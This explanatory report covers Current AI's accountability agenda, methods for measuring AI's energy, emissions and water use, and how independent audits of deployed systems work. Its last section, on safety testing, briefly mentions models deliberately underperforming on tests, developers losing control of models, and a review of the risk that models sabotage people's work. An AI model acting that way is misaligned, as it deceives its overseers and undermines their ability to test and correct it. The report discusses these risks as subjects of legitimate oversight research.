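# Current AI's accountability agenda: measuring AI's public impact and supporting independent audits

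## What Current AI proposed on accountability

Current AI is a non-profit partnership that funds and builds public interest AI, a loose term for AI that serves the public ahead of a company's customers or owners. It launched in Paris on 11 February 2025 during the AI Action Summit, the third in a series of intergovernmental meetings on AI that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Current AI's three aims are data, openness and accountability. The accountability aim covers transparency, audits of AI systems, public engagement, and measuring AI's effects on society and the environment.

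Martin Tisné, the summit's envoy for public interest AI, founded Current AI. He was then chief executive of AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic network. The launch press release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (MacArthur Foundation, 2025), lists seven core partners: the French government, AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations.

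The partners and other donors committed $400 million. In the PR Newswire version of its release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), Current AI added a goal of $2.5 billion in total over five years. Lomas's launch story for TechCrunch, *Google-backed public interest AI partnership launches with $400M+ for open ecosystem building*, described the $2.5 billion as additional, which would make the total $2.9 billion. The MacArthur Foundation, which is in a position to know, gives $2.5 billion as the total, as Current AI does. *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025) called the $400 million an endowment. Lomas's word, "pledges", is safer because promised money may not have been paid yet.

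Sources disagree on the number of governments. The press release has eight in its text and nine in its list of partners, while the PR Newswire version has ten. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives the number as nine but then names ten. Most of the confusion is over Switzerland and India. The press release lists Switzerland but not India, while a footnote to the summit declaration lists India but not Switzerland. Both were among the ten countries that adopted a charter on public interest AI the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted*. The figure of eight probably leaves out France, because Kahn counted France and eight others.

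### The wording of the aim

The accountability aim takes up one line of the press release. Current AI would establish "robust frameworks for transparency, auditing, and public engagement" so that AI systems serve the public interest. The promise to develop "systems to measure AI's social and environmental impact" comes earlier, in a summary of the whole partnership, right after promises about datasets and open-source tools. That order matches the three aims, so the drafters probably saw measurement as the practical side of accountability, though they didn't say so.

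An evaluation tests what an AI system does. If a city uses AI to sort claims for housing benefit, an evaluator might feed the system a thousand sample claims and count the mistakes. Impact measurement estimates how the system affects people or the environment when it is in use, for example how many families lost a benefit they were entitled to, compared with the years when caseworkers decided alone. An audit checks the system, or the organisation that runs it, against a stated standard or question and produces findings that someone can act on. An auditor may run evaluations, but will also want the contract, the complaints file and the records of how often staff overruled the software. An audit is independent if the auditor neither built the system nor depends on its owner for the result.

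Current AI did not explain at the launch what each part of its aim would require. Transparency would need rules on what developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) must disclose, in a form outsiders can compare. Someone would also have to check the disclosures. Companies would then be accountable to whoever reads the disclosures, in practice journalists, regulators and large customers.

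Auditing is harder because it needs an agreed standard, access to the system and its owner's records, and auditors whose income doesn't depend on the owner's goodwill. The findings also need to reach someone who can force a change, such as a regulator, a court or a city council that can cancel the contract, because otherwise the company can ignore them.

Public engagement would require a way for people affected by the system, like the benefit claimants, to influence a decision about it or contest its results, and an official who has to reply. The MacArthur Foundation's page about the partnership has the same line with "public oversight" instead of "public engagement". Oversight implies that the public, or somebody acting for it, can refuse, whereas a company can engage the public by holding a consultation and then ignoring it.

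Companies and public agencies hold most of the data needed to measure AI's impact: who used the system, on whom, with what result, and how much electricity the data centre drew. Regulators and campaigners can use the resulting figures to question the operator, but measurement alone doesn't hold anyone to account.

Current AI also did not name who would be accountable. AI developers are the obvious candidates, and they include two of its core partners, Google and Salesforce. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on data and AI, said Current AI would likely face conflicting pressure from its funders, and that much would depend on who sat on its board. The institute's director, Gaia Marcus, wanted a wide range of funding sources and openness about where the money went. Donor influence is an ordinary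 worry for datasets and translation tools, but I would call it a design problem for audits if an auditor's grant comes partly from Google and the system under audit is Google's.

### What Tisné told the press

Tisné spent most of his launch interviews on data, which he considered the real bottleneck for public interest AI. Kahn's article mentions accountability last, as a field in which Current AI would make grants for transparency, public engagement and the auditing of "AI models and datasets". The mention of datasets goes beyond the press release and is useful, because an auditor who sees only a model's answers may find that it fails for some group of patients but will struggle to show that the training records left those patients out.

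All Global News' *Google AI Partnership Launches with $400M+ Funding* reports that Current AI wanted to work towards consensus on auditing standards, and to include diverse populations and the communities that live with the problems AI is supposed to solve. It also reports that Tisné described the initiative as one of development and implementation, as opposed to policy or regulation. The article is a reworded copy of TechCrunch's interview, so its exact phrasing may not be reliable. The focus on development and implementation limits the accountability aim considerably. Current AI could draft a standard, build a tool or pay an auditor, but it could not oblige a company to give the auditor access. Governments could require access by law, and large buyers could require it by contract.

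Later that year, in a post about an AI governance meeting, Tisné (2025) argued that anyone governing AI should start with "outcomes that matter to people" and find out which efforts work and which don't. This is about as close as he came to explaining why a funder of datasets and open models should also care about measurement.

### The 2025 programme areas

Current AI divided its work for 2025 into programme areas. Their wording here comes second-hand from a listing by Granted AI, a grant-search service, which reproduced the text of Current AI's website. In that text, Current AI announced nine programmes but described ten, six of which relate to accountability.

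| Programme area | What Current AI planned | Part of the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and Accountability | Practical tools, global standards and governance models | Auditing |
| Climate and Sustainability | Better standards for reporting AI's impact on nature and communities | Transparency, impact measurement |
| Health and Human Welfare | Real-world evaluations of how AI affects people and communities | Impact measurement |
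| Trust and Safety Infrastructure | Open-source tools, best practices and benchmarks | Evaluation |
| AI and Children | Best practices and technical standards for developers and deployers | Standards for an audit |
| People and Participation | Global networks for public interest AI | Public engagement |

Audit and Accountability was one of only three areas to get a full paragraph on the site, along with linguistic diversity and health. Current AI said a lack of shared standards and "scalable infrastructure" made meaningful oversight difficult. It did not give examples of the tools, standards and governance models that would address this. A tool could be software that lets an auditor query a system thousands of times and log the answers. A standard would set out what to check and what counts as a failure, and a governance model would determine who appoints the auditor, who pays and who sees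 the findings.

Others had already made this diagnosis. OpenMined's *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* describes a consultation before the summit that recommended global auditing standards, on the grounds that companies had deployed AI faster than anyone had developed independent auditing. OpenMined, which works on privacy-preserving evaluation of AI, says its own submission inspired the recommendation. In July 2026, the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales (2026) was still asking for independent funding and shared methods for the civil society groups, journalists and unions that document harm from AI.

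The health programme's "real-world evaluations" are closer to impact measurement than to evaluation in the narrow sense, because they concern what happens to patients rather than how a model scores. The climate programme, which was more modest, dealt with reporting standards. Current AI called these a "crucial first step", but their value depends on the figures that companies supply. The trust and safety programme's benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, can reveal a fault in a model but little about the hospital or welfare office that uses it. The programme on children came nearest to an obligation, because Current AI wrote of standards that developers and deployers would follow, though it did not specify what would happen if they didn't.

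### What the launch documents left out

Lomas called the initial details "high level", and those on accountability were especially sparse. The launch documents contain no metric for social or environmental impact, no deadline for an audit standard and no budget for the accountability aim. They also give Current AI no power to access a company's systems or records. All Global News reported that about half the money would go to grants and the rest to joint funding programmes on openness, data and accountability, each with its own goals. It did not report how the money would be divided among the three.

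Some of this vagueness is normal for an organisation on its first day. Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee in May and advertised for its first chief executive in July. It has since reorganised its work. When The Next Web published *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, Current AI was presenting itself as a "public option" for AI and had only just started spending.

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) adds very little. Its signatories welcomed a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", which is evidently Current AI, though the statement does not use that name. The platform would support public goods, technical assistance and training projects in a list of fields, where "audit" appears once, between transparency and compute. The signatories, sixty countries and regional bodies according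 to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada, promised to support projects that would help others carry out audits, but did not promise to require any.

The word "audits" may have been a late addition. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes the planned platform as covering data, open models and citizen participation, with no mention of audits.

The declaration's signatories relied partly on other bodies for measurement. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and a network of observatories on AI and jobs. France and two UN agencies also launched a separate Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI at the summit, with 91 partners. Current AI did not explain how its own systems for measuring impact would relate to these efforts.

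MLex's *Paris charter on public-interest AI, open models endorsed by ten nations* (2025) reports that the charter the ten countries adopted promotes accountability at every step of AI design. Digital Policy Alert's summary has this happening through existing frameworks, which suggests no new enforcement body. *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025) also states that public interest "manifests differently for different communities, countries, and contexts", which poses a difficulty for a global audit standard. Such a standard can specify how an auditor samples decisions or documents a test, but it is much less clear that it can define a fair result for both Lagos and Helsinki.

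### The charge that opportunity crowds out accountability

Abeba Birhane, who founded the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Ireland, spoke on a panel about public interest AI at the summit and came away critical. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, Birhane argues that the usual talk of "opportunities and risks" treats building AI as progress and uncovering its harms as delay, which makes accountability seem like an obstacle to innovation. She traces this to the assumption, which she rejects, that AI is good in itself and that wide adoption will benefit the public.

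Birhane argues that funders acting on that assumption give the public more AI: they help public institutions build their own models, apply AI to social problems, or improve existing systems with better data. Better data can make a surveillance system more accurate, and a large, representative set of health records can enrich a company without helping any patients. Birhane does not dismiss all such projects, but alongside them she wants rigorous audits and a shift of power away from large technology companies.

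She does not mention Current AI by name, and part of her argument does not apply to it, because accountability was one of its three aims and auditing had one of the three fullest programme descriptions. Her point about emphasis is better supported. President Macron's statement in the press release is about data, computing power and the growth of AI industries in France and Europe. Tisné's mentions "the harms of unchecked tech development" but not audits. In their open letter supporting the launch, at least as All Global News paraphrases it, technology executives call for datasets, smaller models and open-source AI, but not audits.

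Her objection applies most strongly to the data aim. Current AI planned to open up valuable health datasets, and Tisné told Kahn that governments would have to release such data securely and in a way that preserved privacy. At the launch, nobody proposed that a company using the data submit to an audit in return.

Birhane's list of remedies is far more specific than Current AI's. She asks for public repositories of audit results that feed into an accountability process, databases of AI incidents, and energy figures that separate training models from their everyday use. Current AI's climate programme overlaps with the last of these. She also wants inventories of the AI that governments use, records of how they bought it, and disclosure of military contracts and lobbying. Current AI's programme descriptions contain nothing comparable, and much of that scrutiny would fall on governments, including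 those that were funding Current AI.

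## How AI's social and environmental effects can be measured

So far, other organisations have done the measurement that Current AI promised at its launch, and they have made much more progress on AI's electricity use than on its effects on people. Some of this work comes from two of Current AI's backers, Google and Salesforce. Salesforce co-leads a project that rates models by energy use. The French developer Mistral AI has also published its own study. Granted AI's copy of Current AI's website lists Mistral's chief executive as a supporter but not as a funder.

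### From one request to emissions and water

A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour. An operator can find the energy behind a single AI request by adding up the electricity of every machine that serves the product and dividing by the number of requests. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, did this for Gemini, Google's AI assistant. They listed all the models behind the app, including those that only sort and route requests, traced each one to its machines and measured the power those machines drew. In simplified form, the calculation is:

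energy per prompt = (power × time × PUE, summed over all machines and hours) ÷ number of prompts

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Google's average of 1.09 means that cooling and power conversion add 9% to the electricity its computers use.

The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. AI chips used 0.14 Wh, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, machines on standby 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02. For comparison with earlier studies, Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, which counts only the AI chips in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt.

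Most of the gap between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh comes from the measurement boundary, meaning the list of what an estimate counts. The chips alone averaged 0.14 Wh across all of Google's data centres, so leaving out other equipment accounts for 0.10 Wh of the gap, and picking the most efficient sites accounts for the remaining 0.04 Wh.

The next step is to multiply the prompt's energy use by the emissions per unit of electricity. Google used 94 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour, which gives 0.023 grams for the prompt. Another 0.010 grams, mostly from making the hardware, brings the total to about 0.03. The 94-gram figure is "market-based", meaning that it accounts for the clean electricity Google buys. Google's "location-based" figure, which reflects the grids that supply its data centres, was 345 grams. Using that figure raises the prompt's total to about 0.09 grams, nearly three times as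 much for the same electricity use.

To estimate water use, Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the energy, excluding overhead, by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average consumption of Google's data centres. The result is 0.26 millilitres, or five drops. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, points out that this factor covers only on-site water use, so it omits water evaporated at power stations. Elsworth and colleagues also exclude model training, users' devices and the network outside the data centre.

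### A different boundary

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) presents a life-cycle study of the company's Large 2 model. Mistral carried out the study with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it. The study's results for a single reply differ greatly from Google's.

| | Google | Mistral |
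|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median Gemini text prompt | 400-token reply, roughly a page of text |
| Emissions | 0.03 g CO₂ equivalent | 1.14 g CO₂ equivalent |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Electricity emissions | Market-based | Location-based |
| Hardware manufacture | Included | Included |
| Training | Excluded | Reported separately |

Mistral's published emissions figure is 38 times Google's, and its water figure is more than 170 times as high. The emissions ratio doesn't show how much dirtier Mistral's assistant is, partly because the companies use different accounting methods. The ratio falls to about 12 when Google's emissions are calculated with location-based accounting. Differences in the models, reply length, machine efficiency and the treatment of manufacturing must explain the rest, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes. Even two measurements of the same model,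 Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, differed by a factor of six, according to Elsworth and colleagues.

Mistral also estimated the footprint of training, which Google left out. Large 2 had generated 20,400 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent by January 2025, about as much as 18 billion replies. Mistral labels this the footprint of training but adds "after 18 months of usage", so it may include some use as well. The company called the study a first approximation, partly because nobody has yet compiled a reliable inventory of what it takes to make an AI chip. It suggested that developers could be required to publish two figures, one for training and one for each use.

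Salesforce's project, the AI Energy Score, uses a narrower measurement boundary than either company. Coalition for Sustainable AI's *International Green AI initiatives* lists Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as the project's other lead. The project runs models on identical chips, one request at a time, and mainly compares how much energy the chips use. This is a fair way to rank models, but it provides little information about a real service, in which each chip handles many requests at once. Two of Current AI's core partners therefore back methods that would produce different results for the same model.

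### Why a typical request can't be multiplied

Google chose a median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort an average. The median is a reasonable measure of how much energy an ordinary prompt uses. But a journalist or official who multiplies it by the number of prompts will underestimate total energy use, because the median doesn't reflect how much the most energy-intensive prompts use.

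Suppose an assistant handles 100 requests, of which 90 use 0.2 Wh each and 10 use 5 Wh each. The median is 0.2 Wh. The total is 18 + 50 = 68 Wh, so the mean is 0.68 Wh. Multiplying the median by 100 gives only 20 Wh. The actual total is 3.4 times as large because the ten larger requests, whose size doesn't affect the median, use nearly three quarters of the energy.

Google's median energy figure is an average for one model rather than a strict median of individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. The figure can therefore drop sharply when Google moves ordinary questions to a smaller model, regardless of how much energy the heavy ones use. They report that the median fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Google's *Innovating across our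 operations and supply chain* still features that comparison in 2026, with a note that nobody has independently verified it.

Energy-intensive requests matter more to AI's electricity use every year. According to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but making video, reasoning at length or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the agency expects them to use about 950 in 2030.

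Company totals avoid the problem of averages, though they mix AI with everything else a company does. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025, its water consumption 34% and its emissions 18%. Manufacturing drove most of the rise in emissions. PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%* shows how much the boundary matters here too, because Google could truthfully report either a fall or a steep rise depending on which emissions it counted.

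### Estimates from outside

No AI company has published figures that compare the energy use of its own models, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, tried to make such comparisons with a method called CLEER. Its researchers measured the energy use of more than 20 open models, which anyone can run on their own machines, in over 2,400 tests. They then inferred each closed model's energy use from the open models that performed most like it.

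For the same task, estimated energy use varied more than 30-fold depending on the model. A typical session with an AI agent used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat. Price was a poor guide to energy use, since the cheaper model had the higher estimate in about one in five comparisons. The group also found no meaningful link between a model's release date and its energy use, which seems to contradict the IEA. Both can be right if newer small models use less energy for old tasks while the newest flagship models use as much as their predecessors.

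The figures in Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* are estimates, and some depend on the disclosures they are meant to replace. The group could not test Google's chips directly, so its Gemini figures start from the paper by Elsworth and colleagues. The dashboard's emissions estimates also depend heavily on a default setting, which users can change. It assumes that electricity comes from on-site gas generators emitting 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, nearly seven times Google's market-based factor. Boris Gamazaychikov, the group's chief executive, told Heatmap News that he hoped any developer who thought the numbers were wrong would "prove it with some actual data".

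### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document how much energy the models consume. Providers that don't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The regulator adds that the detailed requirements remain undefined because the standards bodies haven't yet delivered the relevant standards. So a provider could presumably choose either Google's narrow boundary or its full one.

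A developer can also document a figure without publishing it. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* has columns for the EU's AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the developer's model, but none for the public. The authorities receive the information meant for them only when they ask for it.

The European Commission is working on a common method for measuring AI's energy use. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reports that the Commission consulted developers until 15 May. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the study covers both training and use and could lead to an energy and emissions label for AI. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) reports that Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman,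 closed an inquiry into the subject in October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's aims on energy data.

Rules for data centres are further along. In September 2026 the European Commission approved a scheme to rate them, subject to two months' scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. A good rating would show that a data centre wastes little energy or water, but not which models run there or whether their work is needed.

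### The energy observatory

In June 2025, the IEA launched the observatory that governments had welcomed at the Paris summit. Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, had promised it for 10 April. It has interactive tools that show data centres' electricity consumption by region, and 20 case studies of AI use in the energy sector, such as controlling the heating in Stockholm's schools.

The IEA's *Energy and AI Observatory* describes a platform that the agency runs with data from energy and technology companies. The platform is useful for planning power grids but of little use for holding a developer to account, because its regional figures don't identify the energy use of a particular model and its case studies are about AI saving energy. In its 2026 report, the IEA was still asking the technology sector for more systematic disclosure.

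### Effects on people

No meter can measure AI's social effects the way one measures its electricity use. Evaluators usually rely on benchmark scores instead, but a patient's outcome depends on more than the model. A model may correctly diagnose 95 out of 100 written cases. In a clinic, a hurried nurse may enter only half the symptoms or overrule a correct answer, and the pharmacy may not stock the drug. A mediocre model can also help if it catches the one mistake that tired staff often make. Current AI's promise of "real-world evaluations" in health was therefore sensible.

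A real-world study needs a comparison group, because health changes for many reasons at once. Suppose that at twenty clinics, 50 in every 1,000 patients reach hospital too late. A health ministry installs diagnostic software in ten of the clinics, chosen by lot, and makes the other ten wait a year. After a year, the rate has fallen to 30 per 1,000 in the clinics with the software. It has also fallen in the waiting clinics, to 40, perhaps because the district bought ambulances. The software's own effect is therefore closer to 10 fewer late arrivals per 1,000 than to the 20 that a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

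Patients at one clinic share the same staff and roads, so assigning twenty whole clinics with a total of 50,000 patients provides much weaker evidence than assigning 50,000 patients one by one. An average can also hide a group that did worse, such as patients who don't speak the software's language.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the comparison. Counting how often doctors accept the software's advice is quick and cheap, but it only measures how much the software is used. Data on late arrivals, deaths and avoidable return visits take longer to collect but are closer to what patients care about. Researchers also have to decide whose outcomes to count. If some patients stop coming because they distrust the software, the clinic's recorded outcomes may improve only because those patients are no longer included.

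Incident records and reports from the people affected can provide information that is missing from the outcome data. Incident records may show how a harm came about, for example that the software dropped allergies when staff copied a patient's record from one screen to another. They can't show how common the harm is, since nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many patients came to no harm. Interviews with patients who left would reveal distrust that doesn't appear in the clinic's own figures.

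*Impact Matters!* (2026) proposes a method based on interviews. An auditor asks about a project's governance, its data and model, its social, environmental and economic effects, and its "theory of change", meaning the steps by which the project is supposed to do good. The answers feed into a catalogue of criteria for rating the project. Such interviews are a good way to identify projects that never had a plausible way of helping anyone. But without a comparison group, auditors can't use them to establish how much difference a project made.

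### One score or several

Ratings and labels are attractive because few buyers will read a life-cycle study. Mistral wants a scoring system. The EU's data-centre scheme grades energy and water efficiency from A to G, according to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*.

The objection to combining several effects into one score is that someone has to decide how much each effect is worth, and readers of the score rarely see that decision. Data centres, for example, often use water for cooling because it saves electricity. A single score would need a weighting of water against electricity, and a weighting that is fair for rainy Ireland would be a bad one for Arizona. The problem is worse for social effects, because someone would have to weigh shorter waiting times for most patients against missed diagnoses for a few.

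Publishing the measures separately avoids most of this. Mistral published one figure each for carbon, water and materials, so a town short of water can look at the water figure first. The materials figure still involves some judgement, because it converts every metal into an equivalent weight of antimony, a scarce element, according to how fast the world is using up that metal's reserves. A kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kilograms of antimony, and a kilogram of copper as less than a milligram. Mistral published that conversion, so a critic can dispute it without having to break down a combined score.

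## How independent audits work and how they relate to safety testing

Suppose an auditor examines the software a city uses to decide housing benefit claims. In one year, 10,000 eligible people apply. Of these, 8,000 fill in the standard form, and the software wrongly rejects 320 of them, or 4%. The other 2,000 fill in a translated form, and the software wrongly rejects 240, or 12%.

The overall rate is 560 out of 10,000, or 5.6%. A city that looks only at that figure won't notice that people who use the translated form are three times as likely to miss out on money the city owes them.

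### From a complaint to a remedy

The auditor starts without these numbers and has to hear about the problem from somebody, perhaps a housing charity whose clients keep winning their appeals. The auditor then needs a standard, and the choice of standard can decide the result. One common test compares the success rates of two groups and passes the system if the lower rate is at least 0.8 times the higher. Among eligible applicants, the software approves 96% of standard forms and 88% of translated ones, a ratio of 0.92, so the city passes. If the standard compares wrongful rejections instead, the city does badly, because the rate for translated forms (12%) is three times the rate for standard ones (4%).

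In *Assessing AI*, a survey of audit methods for the US digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen (2025) warns that thresholds like 0.8 may not be meaningful. She advises auditors to define what would count as a problem before they run the test.

Next come the records. The software's log won't reveal wrongful rejections, because the software treated every rejection as correct. Experienced caseworkers therefore have to decide a random selection of old claims again, without seeing the software's answer, until they have found 200 eligible people who used the translated form. Suppose the software had rejected 24 of them. That is 12%, but a different 200 people would have given a slightly different figure. The usual margin of error is:

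1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.045

The rate for everyone who used the translated form is therefore roughly between 7.5% and 16.5%. Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. A sample of 200 standard forms with 8 wrongful rejections would give a range of about 1.3% to 6.7%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With only 50 translated forms, the range would be 3% to 21%, and the city could reply that these applicants may be wrongly rejected no more often than anyone else. Drawing 200 people at random from all 10,000 would have the same weakness, since only about 40 of them would have used the translated form.

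The case files show the gap but not its cause, so the auditor can enter the same claims through the standard form and change nothing else. If the software now approves most of the 24, the translated form is probably at fault. Perhaps its question about rent leaves out "per month", so people give a weekly figure and appear to need no help. The auditor has to run this test on the version the city uses, because a demonstration copy from the supplier may have different settings.

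An audit report should give the system version tested, the sample and the margin of error, since the operator may well dispute the method. Bogen describes a monitor who checked the US lender Upstart for discrimination. The monitor and the company reached an impasse over whether a fairer, equally accurate lending model existed, because they disagreed about how to treat statistical uncertainty.

Even if nobody disputes the report, most of the victims remain without their money, because the sample identifies only 24 of them. About 216 others who used the translated form also lost their benefit. To find them, the city has to reopen every rejected claim made on that form. If it refuses, a court or regulator has to order it to.

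At every step, the city or its supplier can withhold something the auditor needs:

| Step | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Choosing the harm and the standard | A list of the systems in use, complaints, appeal results |
| Collecting data | Individual case files, including rejected claims and the form each person used |
| Testing | The live version of the software, with permission to run altered claims |
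| Reporting | A right to publish that the supplier can't veto |
| Forcing a remedy | An authority that can give orders, and contact details for the people affected |

### The tools auditors have

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies and newsrooms. They also mapped 390 audit tools, which could be software, checklists or databases. The total reached 435 in the 2025 version of the study.

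Of the original 390 tools, the researchers counted 184 for setting and managing standards and 116 for analysing a system's performance. Only 43 helped auditors discover harms, 13 supported advocacy, such as organising the people affected, and 2 helped auditors communicate their results. The count for standards overstates the practical help available, because 75 of those tools were statements of principle or similar documents. The benefits auditor couldn't use a statement that AI should be fair to decide whether to compare approvals or wrongful rejections. The map probably also misses some tools from outside the West, since the researchers searched in English.

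Access was one of the practitioners' most frequent complaints. For-profit organisations had built three quarters of the tools that give auditors controlled access to models and data, and auditors often had to explain in advance what they planned to test. One civil society auditor told the researchers, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data".

Others gather data from outside, for example by asking users to donate it or by running automated accounts. One journalist preferred this and warned that "inside access can actually be a trap", because the view from inside is so limited. The benefits auditor could similarly collect rejection letters through the charity. The letters might prove that the harm exists, but the auditor couldn't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many people the software had approved.

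Some newer work addresses the gaps. Zhao, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, designed audit tools with educators in Hawai'i, where public schools must integrate Hawaiian language and culture into their teaching. This should help auditors discover harms, because a local teacher can spot a cultural error that an outside engineer would miss. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports the same shortage of tools for harm discovery and advocacy, and adds multilingual benchmarks. These projects improve audits once an auditor has something to examine, but they don't give auditors access to a company's files.

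### Degrees of independence

Bogen distinguishes between low, medium and high independence in audits. At the low end, a company assesses itself. A medium-independence audit involves a credible checker with little stake in the result. In a highly independent audit, outsiders decide what to examine and how to describe what they find. To place a particular audit on this scale, it helps to ask who chooses the systems and the questions, who controls publication, and whether the auditor hopes for more work from the same company or others like it.

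Self-assessment has the advantage of access. The software supplier's staff might find the faulty rent question in an afternoon, because they can read the code and talk to the person who wrote the form. But Bogen reports that companies often fail to act on bad results from internal tests. Their lawyers may also discourage staff from writing such results down, in case a court demands the documents.

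Outsiders with good access often have it because the company invited them, which makes their independence harder to judge. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models in partnership with their developers, has said that people shouldn't mistake this work for meaningful oversight.

How auditors are paid matters as much as what access they get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. It recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. It also calls for payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the company under audit. A philanthropic fund could be one way to pay them, though Current AI's own funders include companies.

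### Who should set the standards

Current AI's audit programme promised global standards. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing standards is harmful unless a permanent body keeps revising them, because otherwise inconsistent standards multiply and auditors are left with rules for products that no longer exist. For example, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's underlying model and added the ability to work with images in less than a year. In early 2023, programmers built AutoGPT, which chained copies of a language model together to carry out multi-step plans, a use that earlier audits had not tested for.

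Manheim and colleagues propose a board that would update audit methods as the technology changes, and would bring in people whom AI harms as well as those who benefit from it. Auditors would examine how a company collects data, trains its models and monitors them after release, along with its safety culture. The proposal draws on accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where established bodies set or oversee the standards. Manheim and colleagues also acknowledge that companies have sometimes captured drug regulation, and that conflicting national rules have hurt poorer countries.

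The case for a board is strongest for products that change every few months. It is weaker for the city's software because benefits law, which changes slowly, already determines who should get the money. Changing the standard every year also makes it hard for the public to tell whether a system has improved, and lets a company that fails blame the new rules.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body with more power over auditors. Their "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit modelled on the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke a careless auditor's accreditation.

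### How safety testing differs

Safety testers mostly work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They ask whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether its developers could lose control of it. Accountability auditors usually start with a system already in use and the people it affects.

| | Accountability audit | Safety test |
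|---|---|---|
| Subject | A deployed system and its effects on people | Dangerous capabilities and loss of control |
| Access | Case files, complaints, contracts, the live system | The model, ideally before release and with safeguards switched off |
| Auditor | Regulators, researchers, journalists, consultants | Developers, government institutes, specialist groups such as METR |
| Consequence | Compensation, a lawsuit, a cancelled contract | Stronger safeguards, a delayed or restricted release |

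A safety tester has a harder job than an auditor of a benefits system, who can count rejected claims, because the tester is looking for harm that may not have happened yet. If a tester fails to get dangerous advice out of a model, the model may lack the information, it may be deliberately underperforming, or a better prompt might have worked. Testers therefore ask for several versions of a model and for records of its reasoning.

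The results are also harder to publish, because a full account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous, whereas the city can release its whole audit after removing people's names.

Yet both kinds of auditor face similar obstacles. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside testers of frontier models in December 2025 had only the access that ordinary users have. Those with more usually worked under confidential contracts and depended on the developer's goodwill. Shared standards were only starting to appear. Testers typically examined a system once, but the company kept changing it, so a result could be outdated within weeks. The benefits audit would also become outdated if the supplier changed the software a month later.

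Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company, because a well-protected public chatbot reveals little about a riskier model that staff use internally. They define four levels of assurance:

- **Level 1:** A few weeks or months of work on one system, with a limited amount of private information.
- **Level 2:** Months of work, with internal documents, staff interviews and repeats of some of the company's own tests.
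- **Level 3:** An engagement of several years, with full access to the models.
- **Level 4:** Continuous checks strong enough to detect deliberate deception by the company.

They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. In their view, one of the first level 1 audits was METR's review of a report by the AI developer Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work.

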